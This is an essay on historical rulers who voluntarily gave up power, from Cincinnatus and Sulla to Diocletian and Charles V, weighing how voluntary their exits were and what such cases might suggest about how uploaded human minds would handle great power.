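# Rulers who gave up power voluntarily, and what they suggest about uploaded humans

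## What counts as giving up power voluntarily

Rulers can lose power by dying, losing an election, reaching the end of a legal term, or falling to a coup or an invading army. A few have left when they seemed able to stay. In Roman tradition, Cincinnatus took dictatorial power in an emergency and gave it up within weeks. The emperor Diocletian abdicated in 305. George Washington gave up command of a victorious army and, years later, the presidency. The fourth king of Bhutan prepared his country for elections and handed the throne to his son.

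Cases of rulers leaving power are weaker evidence than they seem that a human being can be trusted with great power. People who cite them as proof assume that each ruler left freely, and usually that the ruler gave up power completely, and they overlook the rulers who faced a similar choice and stayed. The same cases are also relevant to the more speculative question of whether a human mind running as software would limit its own power if it ever held a great deal.

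### Four questions to put to an exit

A relinquishment is a ruler's act of leaving office or handing over its powers, whatever the motive. Examples include a signed abdication, a resignation speech and a president's departure from the palace on the last day of the term. A voluntary exit is a relinquishment by a ruler who had a workable way to stay. Almost any ruler can hold on for a few hours, so the mere possibility of staying is little evidence that an exit was voluntary. Voluntariness depends on what the ruler would have had to do or risk to stay, so it comes in degrees. A healthy king with a loyal army and a contented country leaves more freely than a president who could stay only by ordering troops to fire on a crowd.

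Four questions help place a case on that scale and weigh it as evidence: whether the ruler could have stayed, what the ruler would have lost by staying, what the ruler kept, and whether the exit lasted.

Whether a ruler could have stayed in power depends mostly on other people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to turn up for work and taxpayers have to pay. A ruler's dependence is how much he needs this cooperation to stay in power, and it explains how a single message from the army can end a reign. The best evidence of whether he could have stayed is therefore what generals, judges and party bosses were doing in the weeks before he left. The ruler's own account is weaker evidence, since a ruler who was forced out has good reason to say he left by choice.

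The risks of staying in power should be weighed against the risks of leaving. A ruler's exit safety is how well he or she can expect to keep life, liberty and property after leaving, and it varies greatly. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, presents a dataset of the leaders of 188 countries between 1875 and 2004, including what happened to each in the year after losing power. Of the leaders who left regularly, meaning according to their country's rules and conventions, 93% suffered no exile, imprisonment or death. Of those who left irregularly, mostly because domestic opponents used or threatened force, only 19% avoided all three, while 43% went into exile, 18% were imprisoned and 20% died.

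Rulers who expect a quiet retirement are less likely to hang on until they are thrown out. This probably explains part of the gap between how rulers who leave early and rulers who are thrown out fare afterwards, so the gap doesn't show that a frightened ruler would be safe if he resigned. The figures are more useful for judging how much a ruler risks by leaving. Goemans and his co-authors mention Wim Kok, the Dutch prime minister who resigned over his country's part in the Srebrenica massacre and went on to well-paid seats on company boards. They also mention Haiti, where 64% of former leaders suffered some punishment after leaving office, and where a mob dragged one president out of the French legation in 1915 and tore him to pieces. A Haitian president who stepped down voluntarily in those years would have been risking his life, so we could infer much more about him from his resignation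 than we can about Kok from his.

Some rulers leave office but keep residual power, which is influence they retain through another post, a chosen successor, an army or a party. Rafael Trujillo did not hold the presidency of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, but he went on running the country, so Goemans and colleagues count him as its leader throughout. President Calles of Mexico finished his term in 1928 and dominated the government until 1934 through the party he founded. Both men gave up the presidency, but their cases are of little use as examples of restraint.

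Whether an exit counts can also depend on what happens later. A ruler may return after three years, or spend his retirement undermining his successor out of boredom. An exit can also fail to last through no fault of the ruler who left, if he stays away but his successor seizes everything he gave up. We learn little about the first ruler's character from that, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that a single act of restraint will keep power limited.

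An invented case shows how much the answers matter. General Arrano has governed a republic for eleven years when he resigns on television and drives to his farm. Suppose the army was loyal, the courts had just cleared him for another term, he took no part in choosing his successor, and he died on the farm nineteen years later. By any reasonable standard, he left freely.

Arrano could have made the same broadcast and the same drive in different circumstances, and people watching television on the Monday would have seen the same two minutes. In one case, the commander of the capital's garrison tells him on the Sunday that his men will not fire on the crowds, and a foreign ambassador promises him immunity if he is gone by noon. He could perhaps still hold on, with the provincial regiments and a few hundred deaths, but he has little choice left. In another case, nobody threatens him, but the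 new president is his former bodyguard, and Arrano returns to the palace four years later. He is free to stay, but he gives up almost nothing.

### Base rates and selection effects

Even a well-documented voluntary exit is only one case. To learn what rulers tend to do, we need a base rate, which is the share of all rulers in a comparable position who gave up power voluntarily. Five voluntary exits would be a large share of ten opportunities but a negligible share of five thousand. The number of opportunities is hard to count because it includes every ruler who could have left but stayed, most of whom have not drawn the same admiring attention.

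The Archigos dataset comes closest to a complete list of modern rulers. It covers 3,025 spells in power, of which 65% ended in a regular manner, 19% irregularly, 6% through natural death and 2% through removal by a foreign state. Most of the rest had not ended when the data stopped. Modern leaders therefore commonly leave office when the rules require it, so an orderly departure is not always remarkable.

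The 65% is not even a rough rate of voluntary exit, because the "regular" category combines voluntary retirement with term limits and defeat at the polls. Some of these leaders also had little choice to make. The median spell lasted 729 days, and one leader in twenty was out in under three weeks. A prime minister who falls with her coalition after eighteen months is not a useful comparison for a Roman emperor. The data also leave out the famous exits. Cincinnatus, Diocletian and Washington gave up power long before the data start in 1875, and Bhutan's king abdicated in 2006, after they end. Each of these rulers needs a comparison group built by hand, such as other Roman dictators or other absolute monarchs.

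Without that work, a reader relies on the cases that come to mind. This introduces selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the cases we see or remember are not typical of the whole group. Fame is an obvious source. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 rulers out of 1,000 left freely and 980 clung on. A well-read person has heard of 10 of the 20, because giving up a throne makes a good story, and of 50 of the others. Among the rulers she knows, one in six left freely, compared with one in fifty of all rulers.

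Fame may also have the opposite effect and make giving up power look rarer than it is. A president who retires on schedule is easily forgotten, and such exits may be far more common than the celebrated ones. Because the celebrated cases aren't a representative sample, they can't show whether giving up power voluntarily is common or rare.

The way people reach power also distorts the record of rulers, because most of them wanted the job and beat others who also wanted it. Political scientists since Anthony Downs in the 1950s have commonly assumed, as a simplification, that leaders choose their policies to stay in office. Selection for ambition may be even stronger in a country like Haiti. Goemans and his co-authors ask why anyone would take so dangerous a post, and suggest that the wealth it offers, and the risk of persecution for contenders who stay out of power, could make it worth having.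 If ambition helps people become rulers, their record may understate how readily an ordinary person would give up power.

The direction of the bias depends on how a ruler came to power. Hereditary monarchs inherit the throne with much less of a contest, and voters or a council of elders may pick someone precisely because he seems unlikely to cling to power. It is therefore safer to consider how each ruler came to power than to apply one correction to all of them.

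### What an upload is, and why past rulers might matter

An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a human mind running as software, made by copying a particular brain's structure and workings. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes one possible method, which is to freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model that reproduces how neurons behave. A program that only imitates someone's behaviour is not an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could copy the writer's style, but it would lack whatever caused her to act as she did, so it would probably fail in situations unlike those in the diary, which for most people would include holding supreme power.

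Uploads are software, so they could be backed up and copied. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in Extropy (1994), a magazine about future technology, that this requires only the ability to read out an upload's state and write it into new hardware. Two copies would start out identical and diverge as their experiences differed. Uploads could also run much faster than a brain. In one of Hanson's worked examples, an upload thinks about 260 times faster than an ordinary person, so it would experience more than a thousand years during a four-year term of office.

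Nobody has uploaded a human or anything else. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) described the largest complete wiring map by number of neurons in September 2026. The map is of a male fruit fly, which has about 166,000 neurons compared with a human's 86 billion. A working model also requires more than a map. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains that scientists cannot reliably infer a connection's strength from an image. To learn how, they would need detailed images paired with recordings of the same tissue, and such data do not exist at scale.

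In March 2026, Michael Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that his company, Eon Systems, had uploaded a fruit fly. Two days later, the company's engineers acknowledged in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that the model largely lacked learning and internal states such as hunger, and that separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, controlled its walking. The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, replied in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a model without an individual animal's memories is a generic model, not an upload. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, puts a functional digital twin of the human brain on a twenty-year horizon, but even that might not be a copy of a particular person.

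Past rulers are relevant because an upload would start out with a particular person's character. Hanson compares uploading to moving a program onto a new machine without understanding how it works. Engineers who worked that way would copy the original's vanity, loyalties and taste for command along with everything else, and would not know how to remove them. If so, what people have done with great power is evidence about what uploaded people would do with it, and there are no uploads yet to study directly. It is unclear how far this evidence applies, since no past ruler could copy himself and all of them needed other people to rule.

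## Cincinnatus and the Roman dictators

Cincinnatus is the classic example of a ruler who gave up power, and George Washington's admirers later compared Washington to him. Cincinnatus is famous for resigning as dictator after sixteen days in 458 BC. The Roman Republic normally had two consuls, elected for a year, who ran the government and commanded the armies. In an emergency, a consul could name a dictator, who outranked both consuls.

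### Sixteen days in 458 BC

The usual version comes from Livy's history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, which Canon Roberts translated in 1912. Livy wrote more than four centuries after the event. In his account, the Aequi, a people from the hills east of Rome, had surrounded the consul Minucius and his army on Mount Algidus. Five horsemen escaped before the army was completely surrounded and brought the news to Rome. The other consul's response was inadequate, so the Romans turned to Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus. A deputation from the Senate found him ploughing or digging a ditch on his four acres across the Tiber. He asked his wife Racilia to bring his toga and wiped off the sweat and dust, and the deputation told him that he was dictator.

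Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek historian of Livy's time, also writes that messengers summoned Cincinnatus. The prefect of the city sends them in the passage quoted in Ancient Origins' *The Roman Dictator Cincinnatus*. Livy adds that a crowd of plebeians, the common people of Rome, were not at all pleased to see the new dictator arrive. They thought the office had too much power and that Cincinnatus was more dangerous than the office itself.

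The next day Cincinnatus closed the shops and ordered every man of military age to report by sunset with his weapons, twelve stakes and five days' food, according to the abridgement of Livy that Davis (1913) printed as *How Cincinnatus Saved a Roman Army*. The army reached Algidus at midnight and fenced the Aequi in with a trench and the stakes. By dawn the Aequi had a Roman army on either side of them and were asking for terms. Cincinnatus let them live, but made them walk under a "yoke" of three spears to admit defeat. In *Ab urbe condita* he then gave all the plunder to his own soldiers and none to the men he had rescued, and demoted Minucius to staff officer. He resigned on the sixteenth day of a six-month appointment.

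Livy wrote that Cincinnatus would have resigned sooner if a trial had not detained him. The defendant, Marcus Volscius, had given the evidence that drove Cincinnatus's son Caeso into exile, and the family pursued him for false testimony. The tribunes, whom the plebeians elected to protect them, had been blocking the case. They were afraid to do so with a dictator in the city, and Volscius went into exile. So even in Livy's admiring account, Cincinnatus kept his emergency powers a little longer than the emergency lasted, and his family benefited.

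Most historians accept that Cincinnatus existed and was dictator in 458 BC, but they doubt many of the details. The rescue closely resembles two later episodes, a victory by another Cincinnatus in 380 BC and the rescue of another Minucius in 217 BC, and some historians think Roman writers made up the whole campaign. The small farm is also doubtful, because the family was rich. Tradition says a ruinous fine over Caeso's case made Cincinnatus poor, but modern historians tend to regard that story as a later invention. The account is probably better evidence of what later Romans admired than of what Cincinnatus decided in 458.

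### The rules of the office

Rome appointed a dictator for a particular task. The Senate usually advised a consul on whom to choose, the consul named the dictator in a ceremony at night, and an assembly confirmed his authority. Many dictators fought wars. Others held elections while the consuls were away, or hammered a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple to ward off disease. Custom required a dictator to resign as soon as he had finished his task. The traditional maximum term was six months, but the Senate or the people could extend it, and some historians doubt that it was ever a firm rule.

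Under Roman law, a dictator could remain in office past his six-month term. Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, draws on the legal historian Ugo Coli to explain that a consul's office lapsed automatically at the end of his year, while a dictator kept his until he formally abdicated or died. Romans still regarded staying on after the task was done as an abuse.

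In practice a dictator would have found it hard to stay in power. The consuls and other officials kept their posts under him, and he needed the Senate's permission to draw money from the treasury. A dictator appointed to hold elections could not take over an army against the Senate's wishes. In 249 BC a consul named a freed slave, Claudius Glicia, as dictator, and Glicia had to resign before he had picked a deputy. Ancient writers disagree about whether the tribunes could veto a dictator and whether a citizen could appeal against his sentence. They also disagree about whether he could be prosecuted after leaving office, though a surviving law implies that he could.

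A dictator's dependence on his soldiers was probably a stronger check than any of these. The army of 458 was made up of conscripted citizens who had left their shops and farms that afternoon with food for five days. They seem unlikely to have kept Cincinnatus in power against the Senate for a year.

Modern lists contain 84 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, several of them doubtful, and there seems to be no clear case of a dictator refusing to leave office before Sulla. John the Lydian, a Byzantine official whom Vervaet quotes, wrote that no dictator kept power for more than six months and that one held it for a single day. There are two possible exceptions to the six-month limit. In Roman tradition, the Senate kept the general Camillus in office for about a year after the Gauls sacked the city in 390 BC. One official list also has four years in the late fourth century with a dictator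 and no consuls, but no other source supports this, and it may be an error.

Close to 100% of the early dictators therefore gave up power, though that figure needs some discounting. About a quarter of the 84 took office mainly to run elections, and giving up that job was no great sacrifice. The record of the first two centuries is also shaky, since Romans began to write history only around 200 BC, and writers who had lived through later dictatorships had reason to idealise the old ones. Even so, Cincinnatus was following a rule that other dictators also followed, and he was unusual, if at all, in how quickly he finished.

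### The killing of Spurius Maelius

Cincinnatus returned to power in 439 BC, when he was about eighty. Spurius Maelius, a rich corn dealer, had won a following by giving grain to the poor during a shortage, and an official named Minucius accused him of plotting to become king. The consul, a kinsman of Cincinnatus, told the Senate that citizens' right of appeal left him too weak to punish such a crime. According to Livy, he asked for a man "unshackled by the laws" and nominated Cincinnatus, who at first refused and then gave in.

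The dictator's deputy, Servilius Ahala, went to the Forum and summoned Maelius to stand trial. Maelius fled into the crowd, begging the plebeians to protect him, but Ahala caught and killed him. According to Livy, Cincinnatus said "Well done!" and told the assembly that the killing was lawful even if Maelius was innocent of treason, because he had disobeyed a summons. Cincinnatus then had Maelius's house pulled down. In an ancient summary of Livy, which Lendering translated in *Livy, Periochae 1-5*, Cincinnatus orders the killing himself.

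Cincinnatus resigned again, after 21 days. Historians are less sure of this episode than of the first. The story conveniently explains the name of an open space in Rome, the Aequimaelium, and the dictator may have been a different member of the clan. It is also hard to believe that a grain dealer who had never held even a minor office expected to become king. If the story is broadly true, Cincinnatus gave up absolute power promptly both times, but the second time he used it to defend the killing of an untried man who was popular with the poor. His ancient admirers did not always distinguish the virtue of giving power back from the virtue of using it well.

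Cincinnatus could probably have served the rest of his six-month term in 458 BC without breaking any rule, so his early departure was voluntary in that limited sense. Staying for years would have meant defying the Senate, the tribunes and his own soldiers. He lost very little by leaving. He had no reason to fear for his life or property, he kept his rank, and his relatives continued to hold high office. He ran for office in 450 BC and lost. He remained out of office for nineteen years, until the Senate asked him back, and the custom he had followed continued long after his death.

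### Sulla's dictatorship without a time limit

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictators for 120 years. Then Lucius Cornelius Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, revived the office in a new form. Vervaet's earlier article, *The lex Valeria and Sulla's Empowerment as Dictator (82-79 BCE)* (2004), explains how. A senior senator, Valerius Flaccus, passed a law requiring himself to appoint Sulla dictator until Sulla himself judged that he had finished writing laws and restoring the Republic. Sulla could put any citizen to death without appeal, his decisions had the force of law, and he held supreme command throughout the Roman world.

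Sulla had already begun the proscriptions, in which he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill and whose property the state then seized. Appian, writing in the second century AD, says in *Civil Wars* that Sulla killed or banished 90 senators, 15 former consuls and 2,600 members of the wealthy class known as knights. When Lucretius Ofella, a friend who had won a decisive siege for him, ran for consul against his orders, Sulla had him killed in the Forum and told the assembled people that he had done it.

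Sulla then resigned as dictator. Appian described him dismissing his bodyguard and the attendants who carried axes before him, and offering to explain his actions to anyone who asked. He still walked to the Forum with a few friends while people stared. One boy followed him home shouting abuse, and Sulla put up with it. Appian, who wrote more than a century before Diocletian abdicated, knew of kings who had handed power to their sons, but of nobody else who had returned so much of it to the people he had oppressed.

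Historians disagree about when Sulla resigned the dictatorship, proposing dates from mid-81 BC to the summer of 79. Inscriptions from 80 call him consul and never dictator, which favours an early date. Vervaet argues for the start of 79. Appian wrote explicitly that Sulla was both consul and dictator in 80, and Cicero later boasted of having defended a client that year against Sulla's "domination". In Vervaet's reconstruction, Sulla withdrew in stages. He invited the ordinary officials to resume their duties in 81, governed as one of two consuls in 80 with the dictatorship in reserve, and resigned early in 79 when he judged it safe. On Vervaet's dating, he held unlimited power for over two years. The dispute matters less for when he gave up office altogether, since he was consul until the end of 80 on any view.

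### Why Sulla resigned

In 1931 the French historian Jérôme Carcopino proposed that Sulla wanted to be king and that a coalition of his own supporters, led by the young general Pompey, forced him to resign after the elections of 79 BC. Vervaet rejects this, as Ronald Syme did before him, because the ancient accounts place the resignation before those elections. Appian also wrote that nobody was troubling Sulla when he resigned.

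Appian thought Sulla retired because he was tired of war, power and Rome, and liked the country. That may be right, but Appian lived two centuries later and was plainly guessing. Illness is another possible reason, since Sulla died in 78 BC at about sixty. But Appian described him as still vigorous when he retired to his estate at Cumae, where he hunted and fished, and wrote that he died of a sudden fever.

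The best-supported explanation for Sulla's resignation is that he thought he had finished his work. He was appointed to restore the Republic, and a restored Republic could not have a permanent dictator. He had rewritten the laws, doubled the size of the Senate and stripped the tribunes of most of their power. A short ancient biography links the resignation to this work, and Vervaet thinks Sulla always meant to abdicate once it was complete. Vervaet adds that Sulla could have made himself dictator for life after the civil war, and that once in office he still had the legal power to extend his term for life. He did neither, which is good evidence that he did not want to rule until he died.

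Sulla's resignation is weaker evidence that he objected to absolute power on principle. He had used such power without much hesitation, and the constitution he left behind favoured his own side. He seems to have believed in government by the Senate, a principle of sorts that required him to step down eventually.

Sulla could act on it safely because so many men relied on his safety for their own. Appian counted 120,000 veterans across Italy, to whom Sulla had given land and money, and 10,000 freed slaves in Rome who had taken his family name, Cornelius. Many of the veterans lived in Campania and Etruria, regions that had resisted him, though historians disagree about whether he meant the settlements as garrisons. Without such support, giving up power would normally have been very dangerous for a man who had killed so many people.

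Sulla could therefore have stayed much more easily than Cincinnatus, and probably at little immediate risk. His exit was more voluntary but less complete, because he kept so much power. There is some evidence that he did not use all of it. Two or three years before the elections of 79, he had killed Ofella merely for standing for election. In 79 the voters chose Marcus Aemilius Lepidus, whom Sulla disliked, as one of the next year's consuls. According to Plutarch, whom Vervaet quotes, Sulla stayed away from the voting and only sharply rebuked Pompey, who had campaigned for Lepidus.

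Sulla never returned to office, but the arrangements he had made did not last. The two consuls of 78 BC quarrelled on their way back from his funeral, and one of them, Lepidus, soon brought an army to Rome and lost a battle near the Campus Martius, just outside the old city. By 70 BC the tribunes had regained the powers Sulla had taken from them. Sulla had also shown ambitious generals that they could use an army to win a dictatorship with no time limit, and his resignation did not undo that.

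### Caesar's dictatorship for life

Julius Caesar became dictator in 49 BC, during another civil war. From late 48 he held the office for fixed periods instead of for a task, which Vervaet regards as a sharper break with tradition than anything Sulla had done. To stay in office, a dictator with a task must at least claim that it is unfinished. Early in 44 Caesar accepted the dictatorship for life.

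Titus Ampius, a political opponent of Caesar, reported him as saying that the Republic was a mere name without substance, and that Sulla did not know his ABC when he gave up the dictatorship. Ampius may have exaggerated, but the remark fits a difference between the two men. Unlike Sulla, Caesar apparently did not think there was a Republic to hand power back to.

Sulla and Caesar held the dictatorship without its old limits, and only Sulla gave it up. Two cases are far too few to give a base rate, but scores of earlier dictators had resigned and none had clearly refused to. Changes in the office and the armies explain this difference more easily than a sudden decline in Roman character. The earlier dictators had led citizens who soon went home, while Sulla and Caesar commanded soldiers who expected land and pay from their general. Caesar had been dictator for life for only a few weeks when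 a group of senators stabbed him to death on 15 March 44 BC, and the Romans then abolished the office.

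## Diocletian, Charles V and other monarchs who abdicated

Julius Caesar's heir Augustus became the first Roman emperor in 27 BC. Unlike the early dictators, an emperor had no set task to finish, and in practice he ruled until he died. No emperor gave up the throne voluntarily until Diocletian did on 1 May 305, and unlike Cincinnatus, he had no rule requiring him to.

### Diocletian's resignation in 305

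Diocletian was an army officer from Dalmatia, on the eastern shore of the Adriatic. Soldiers proclaimed him emperor in 284, after fifty years in which most emperors had died violently within a few years of taking power. He apparently concluded that one man could not defend every frontier. In 286 he gave a fellow officer, Maximian, the same title he held, Augustus. In 293 each Augustus took a deputy, called a Caesar, with Galerius serving in the east and Constantius in the west. Historians call this the Tetrarchy, or rule of four.

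On the day he abdicated, Diocletian gathered officers and soldiers on a hill three miles from Nicomedia, his capital in what is now north-western Turkey. The army had proclaimed him emperor there. He told them in tears that he was unwell, needed rest and was handing the empire to stronger men. Maximian resigned in Milan the same day. Galerius and Constantius became the new Augusti, and Severus and Maximinus Daza replaced them as Caesars.

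Lactantius, a Christian, wrote the only surviving contemporary account of how Diocletian came to abdicate, in *Of the Manner in Which the Persecutors Died*. Diocletian had begun a brutal persecution of Christians in 303. According to Lactantius, the emperor fell ill on a winter journey from Rome and spent most of the following year travelling in a litter. Late in 304 he collapsed after dedicating a circus in Nicomedia. On 13 December there was weeping in the palace, and the city thought he was dead. When he appeared in public again on 1 March 305, he was so thin that people hardly recognised him. Lactantius also says he was insane for part of each day.

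According to Lactantius, Galerius then arrived and told Diocletian that he was too old and weak to govern. Diocletian replied that sinking into obscurity would be unseemly for a man of his rank, and unsafe, since he must have made many enemies in so long a reign. He offered to make all four rulers Augusti instead. Galerius refused. He complained that he had spent fifteen years fighting barbarians on the Danube while others governed richer and quieter lands, and warned that he would look after his own interests if Diocletian stayed. Diocletian, who had heard that Galerius was enlarging his army, burst into tears and gave in.

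If that is true, the abdication was closer to a coup than to an act of restraint. But Lactantius wrote to show God punishing the persecutors, and he is unlikely to have had a reliable report of a private conversation. Nappo (2018), in *On Diocletian's So-Called Abdication*, argues that Diocletian had already decided to abdicate by November 303, before he fell ill. He and Maximian were in Rome that month to celebrate twenty years in power. Several ancient writers mention an agreement between them to retire, which Maximian apparently swore to in the temple of Jupiter. Maximian had ruled for a year less than Diocletian, but Egyptian papyri show that officials adjusted his regnal years at this point to make the two reigns equal, which they had not done for earlier anniversaries.

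The two emperors may have made the adjustment simply to share a grand festival, so Nappo goes too far in thinking that only a planned joint retirement can explain it. The evidence for the oath comes partly from court orators, who had good reason to make the emperors' decision look dignified. Nappo's other arguments are better. Diocletian was recovering from his illness when he resigned, which would be an odd time to resign because of it. Illness also doesn't explain why he made Maximian, who was apparently healthy, resign with him. The enormous fortified palace where he retired, at Split in modern Croatia, must have taken years to build.

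Diocletian probably planned to leave, and illness probably delayed him. Galerius may still have influenced who came next, and Nappo allows that he may have suggested the names. One new Caesar was Galerius's relative and the other his friend, while the adult sons of Maximian and Constantius were passed over. A ruler can abdicate freely and still lose control of the succession, and in this case the succession caused most of the harm.

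Lactantius also writes that Galerius intended to resign after his own twentieth anniversary in power, with loyal colleagues in place to protect him in old age. Galerius died in 311, before he could do so. His plan fits the idea that Diocletian meant retirement after twenty years to become a regular practice. It also suggests that even an ambitious man might find retirement attractive if he could make it safe.

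### What Diocletian kept

Nappo calls the abdication "so-called" because Diocletian and Maximian took the title of senior Augustus instead of becoming private citizens. Inscriptions from the following year list them ahead of the ruling emperors, with the added title of fathers of the emperors and Caesars. Coins from Lyon have the legend "our lord Diocletian, eternal Augustus". Nappo thinks they gave up military command but kept enough legal authority and prestige to act as arbiters among their successors. Diocletian was consul again in 308.

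The titles are weak evidence of real power, because Diocletian's successors controlled the mints and had good reason to advertise a link with the man who had appointed them. A better test is whether they did what he wanted. In November 308 Galerius called a conference at Carnuntum, on the Danube, because several men were claiming to be emperor. Diocletian attended, and Nappo credits him with making Maximian, who had returned to power, step down a second time. But the wider conflict continued. A few years later Maximinus Daza exiled Diocletian's daughter Valeria, who had refused to marry him, and ignored her father's pleas to send her back. Diocletian evidently had some influence over his old colleague but very little over the younger men with armies.

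Maximian used the conference to ask Diocletian to take back the throne with him. According to the *Epitome de Caesaribus*, a short Latin history that Banchich (2018) translated, Diocletian replied that nobody who had seen the vegetables he had planted at Salona, near his palace, would suggest such a thing. In most retellings the vegetables are cabbages. The *Epitome* dates from the end of the fourth century or later, nearly ninety years after the conference, so the wording may have been invented. The refusal itself is better supported, because Zosimus, another late historian, also wrote that Diocletian turned Maximian down, since he did not want to lose his quiet life.

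By then the Tetrarchy was falling apart. Constantius had died in 306, little more than a year after the abdication, and his soldiers had proclaimed his son Constantine emperor. Maximian's son Maxentius seized Rome a few months later. The wars that followed lasted, with pauses, until 324, when Constantine defeated his last rival and ruled alone. Diocletian died in about 312. Lactantius wrote that he starved himself in grief, though later historians have doubted it. Licinius, an emperor of the next generation, had Diocletian's wife and daughter put to death.

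Diocletian stayed out of power, refusing a direct invitation to return. His arrangement for limiting how long emperors ruled did not last, because it relied on his personal authority over the other three emperors, which he gave up when he abdicated.

### Maximian's return

Maximian is a useful comparison because he held the same rank as Diocletian and resigned on the same day under the same plan. Eutropius, a fourth-century historian whom Nappo cites, wrote that Maximian had agreed unwillingly. Edward Gibbon, in his eighteenth-century history of the empire, described Maximian's "haughty, turbulent spirit" and thought that only respect for Diocletian had restrained it.

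Maximian stayed retired for about eighteen months. Late in 306 he joined his son Maxentius in Rome and became emperor again. In 307 he married his daughter to Constantine and gave him the title of Augustus. In 308 he tried to depose Maxentius, but the soldiers preferred his son, and Maximian fled to Constantine's court. After the conference at Carnuntum he was a private citizen again until 310, when he tried to seize power from Constantine. Constantine captured him at Marseille, and he died there soon afterwards, probably because Constantine forced him to kill himself.

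The two abdications looked alike on 1 May 305, and the difference appeared only when a chance to return came up.

### How other emperors' reigns ended

*Causes of Death Among the Caesars* (Retief and Cilliers, 2005) counts 77 emperors between 27 BC and AD 476, excluding usurpers whom Rome never recognised and emperors who ruled from Constantinople. Seventy died in office and seven abdicated. The paper classifies only Diocletian's and Maximian's abdications as voluntary. Voluntary abdication therefore ended 2.6% of the reigns, or 1.3% if Maximian's reluctance disqualifies him.

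About half of the 77 died by murder or execution, and about a third died of natural causes. Most of the others killed themselves or died in battle. The paper has some errors, including dating Maximian's suicide five years too early, but its overall picture agrees with a count by the engineer Joseph Saleh. He found that 62% of the 69 rulers of the unified empire, from Augustus to Theodosius, died violently (described in Georgia Tech, 2020).

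Few emperors retired despite these odds, partly because leaving was dangerous too. Of the five emperors whom Retief and Cilliers count as forced to abdicate, three were executed soon afterwards. A former emperor was an obvious figurehead for the next rebellion, so his successor had a strong reason to kill him. Few emperors could count on their successors to leave them alone. Sulla had his veterans to protect him, while Diocletian had a fortress, the prestige of twenty successful years, and successors who owed him their positions.

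The low rate of abdication is weaker evidence of emperors' appetite for power than it seems. Some of the other 75 might have abdicated if they had expected to survive it. Many also died too soon to have much choice, since emperors after AD 193 ruled for an average of only six years.

### Charles V in Brussels

Gibbon compared Diocletian with Charles V, who gave up an even larger collection of territories 1,250 years later. Charles inherited the Netherlands, Spain, much of Italy and Spain's growing empire in the Americas. In 1519 a group of princes also elected him Holy Roman Emperor, the nominal overlord of Germany.

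Charles V gave up his lands and titles in stages. On 25 October 1555 he appeared before the representatives of the Netherlands in Brussels, leaning on the shoulder of the young William of Orange, and handed those provinces to his son Philip. He reminded the audience that he had made forty journeys across Europe and to Africa, and said he no longer had the strength to govern. In January 1556 he gave Philip Spain and its possessions in Italy and America. In September he resigned the imperial title in favour of his brother Ferdinand, though the German electors did not accept the change until 1558.

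Charles was 55 and had suffered from gout for more than half his life. By the 1550s he often could not walk or hold a pen. In 2006 Spanish researchers published physical evidence of the disease, reporting that uric acid crystals had destroyed the joint in a mummified piece of his finger.

His policies were also failing. He had spent much of his reign trying to keep Germany Catholic, and in 1547 he won a great victory over the Protestant princes. But in 1552 his former ally Maurice of Saxony turned on him and forced him to flee from Innsbruck across the Alps. Charles then lost thousands of men in a failed winter siege of Metz. In September 1555, a month before the ceremony in Brussels, the Peace of Augsburg allowed each German prince to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism. Charles wanted no part in it and had left Ferdinand to negotiate it. He had also borrowed so heavily against future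 Spanish taxes and American silver that Philip suspended payments to the crown's bankers in 1557.

None of this forced Charles to abdicate. No army was marching on Brussels, nobody in Spain was trying to depose him, and earlier kings had governed through worse illness and heavier defeats. Staying would have meant constant pain and responsibility for a religious settlement that he thought wicked. Leaving put him in little danger, since his heir was a dutiful son of 28 who had no reason to harm him. His abdication was about as voluntary as any by a powerful monarch, although he was giving up a job that had become miserable.

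Charles also left the power of the crown intact. Philip received nearly everything Charles had held outside Germany and Austria, with no new restrictions on how he used it. Splitting the inheritance reduced what any one man ruled, but Charles had tried to avoid that. In 1551 he had pressed his relatives into an agreement that would eventually have made Philip emperor after Ferdinand. The Germans disliked the idea, and the family dropped it. Ferdinand had governed the Austrian lands for decades and was already the emperor's elected successor, so Charles could not easily have given the title to anyone else.

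### Charles's retirement at Yuste

In February 1557 Charles moved to Yuste, a remote monastery in western Spain. He lived in a house he had ordered built against the church wall, with about fifty servants, a collection of clocks, and supplies of beer and pickled fish that his doctors disapproved of. Couriers brought him regular news.

At first Charles tried to avoid government business. Philip was at war with France and the Pope, and in 1557 he sent his closest adviser to ask Charles to leave the monastery and help. Charles refused to leave but began pressing officials in Spain for money. When the authorities in Seville let merchants collect a shipment of silver that the crown had meant to seize, he wrote angrily to demand that the officials responsible go to prison in chains. In 1558, after the Inquisition discovered a group of Protestants in Valladolid, he urged his daughter Juana, who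 was governing Spain in Philip's absence, to punish them without mercy.

Charles still influenced policy after abdicating, but as a formidable parent with no office. He had to persuade Juana and Philip, who commanded the officials and the troops. He never tried to take back any power, and he died at Yuste in September 1558. Philip ruled until 1598. The arrangement lasted, probably because Charles gave power to people whom everyone already expected to have it. Diocletian, by contrast, had passed over two grown men with plausible claims and armies willing to back them.

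### The wider record of European monarchs

No published figure shows how unusual Charles was. The most relevant dataset, from Kokkonen and Sundell's *Delivering Stability* (2014), covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. *Delivering Stability* counts a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. It treats a voluntary abdication as a peaceful end to a reign, like a natural death. That is sensible in a study of why some monarchs lost their thrones to domestic opponents, but the tables give no separate total for abdications, so we can't calculate a base rate from them.

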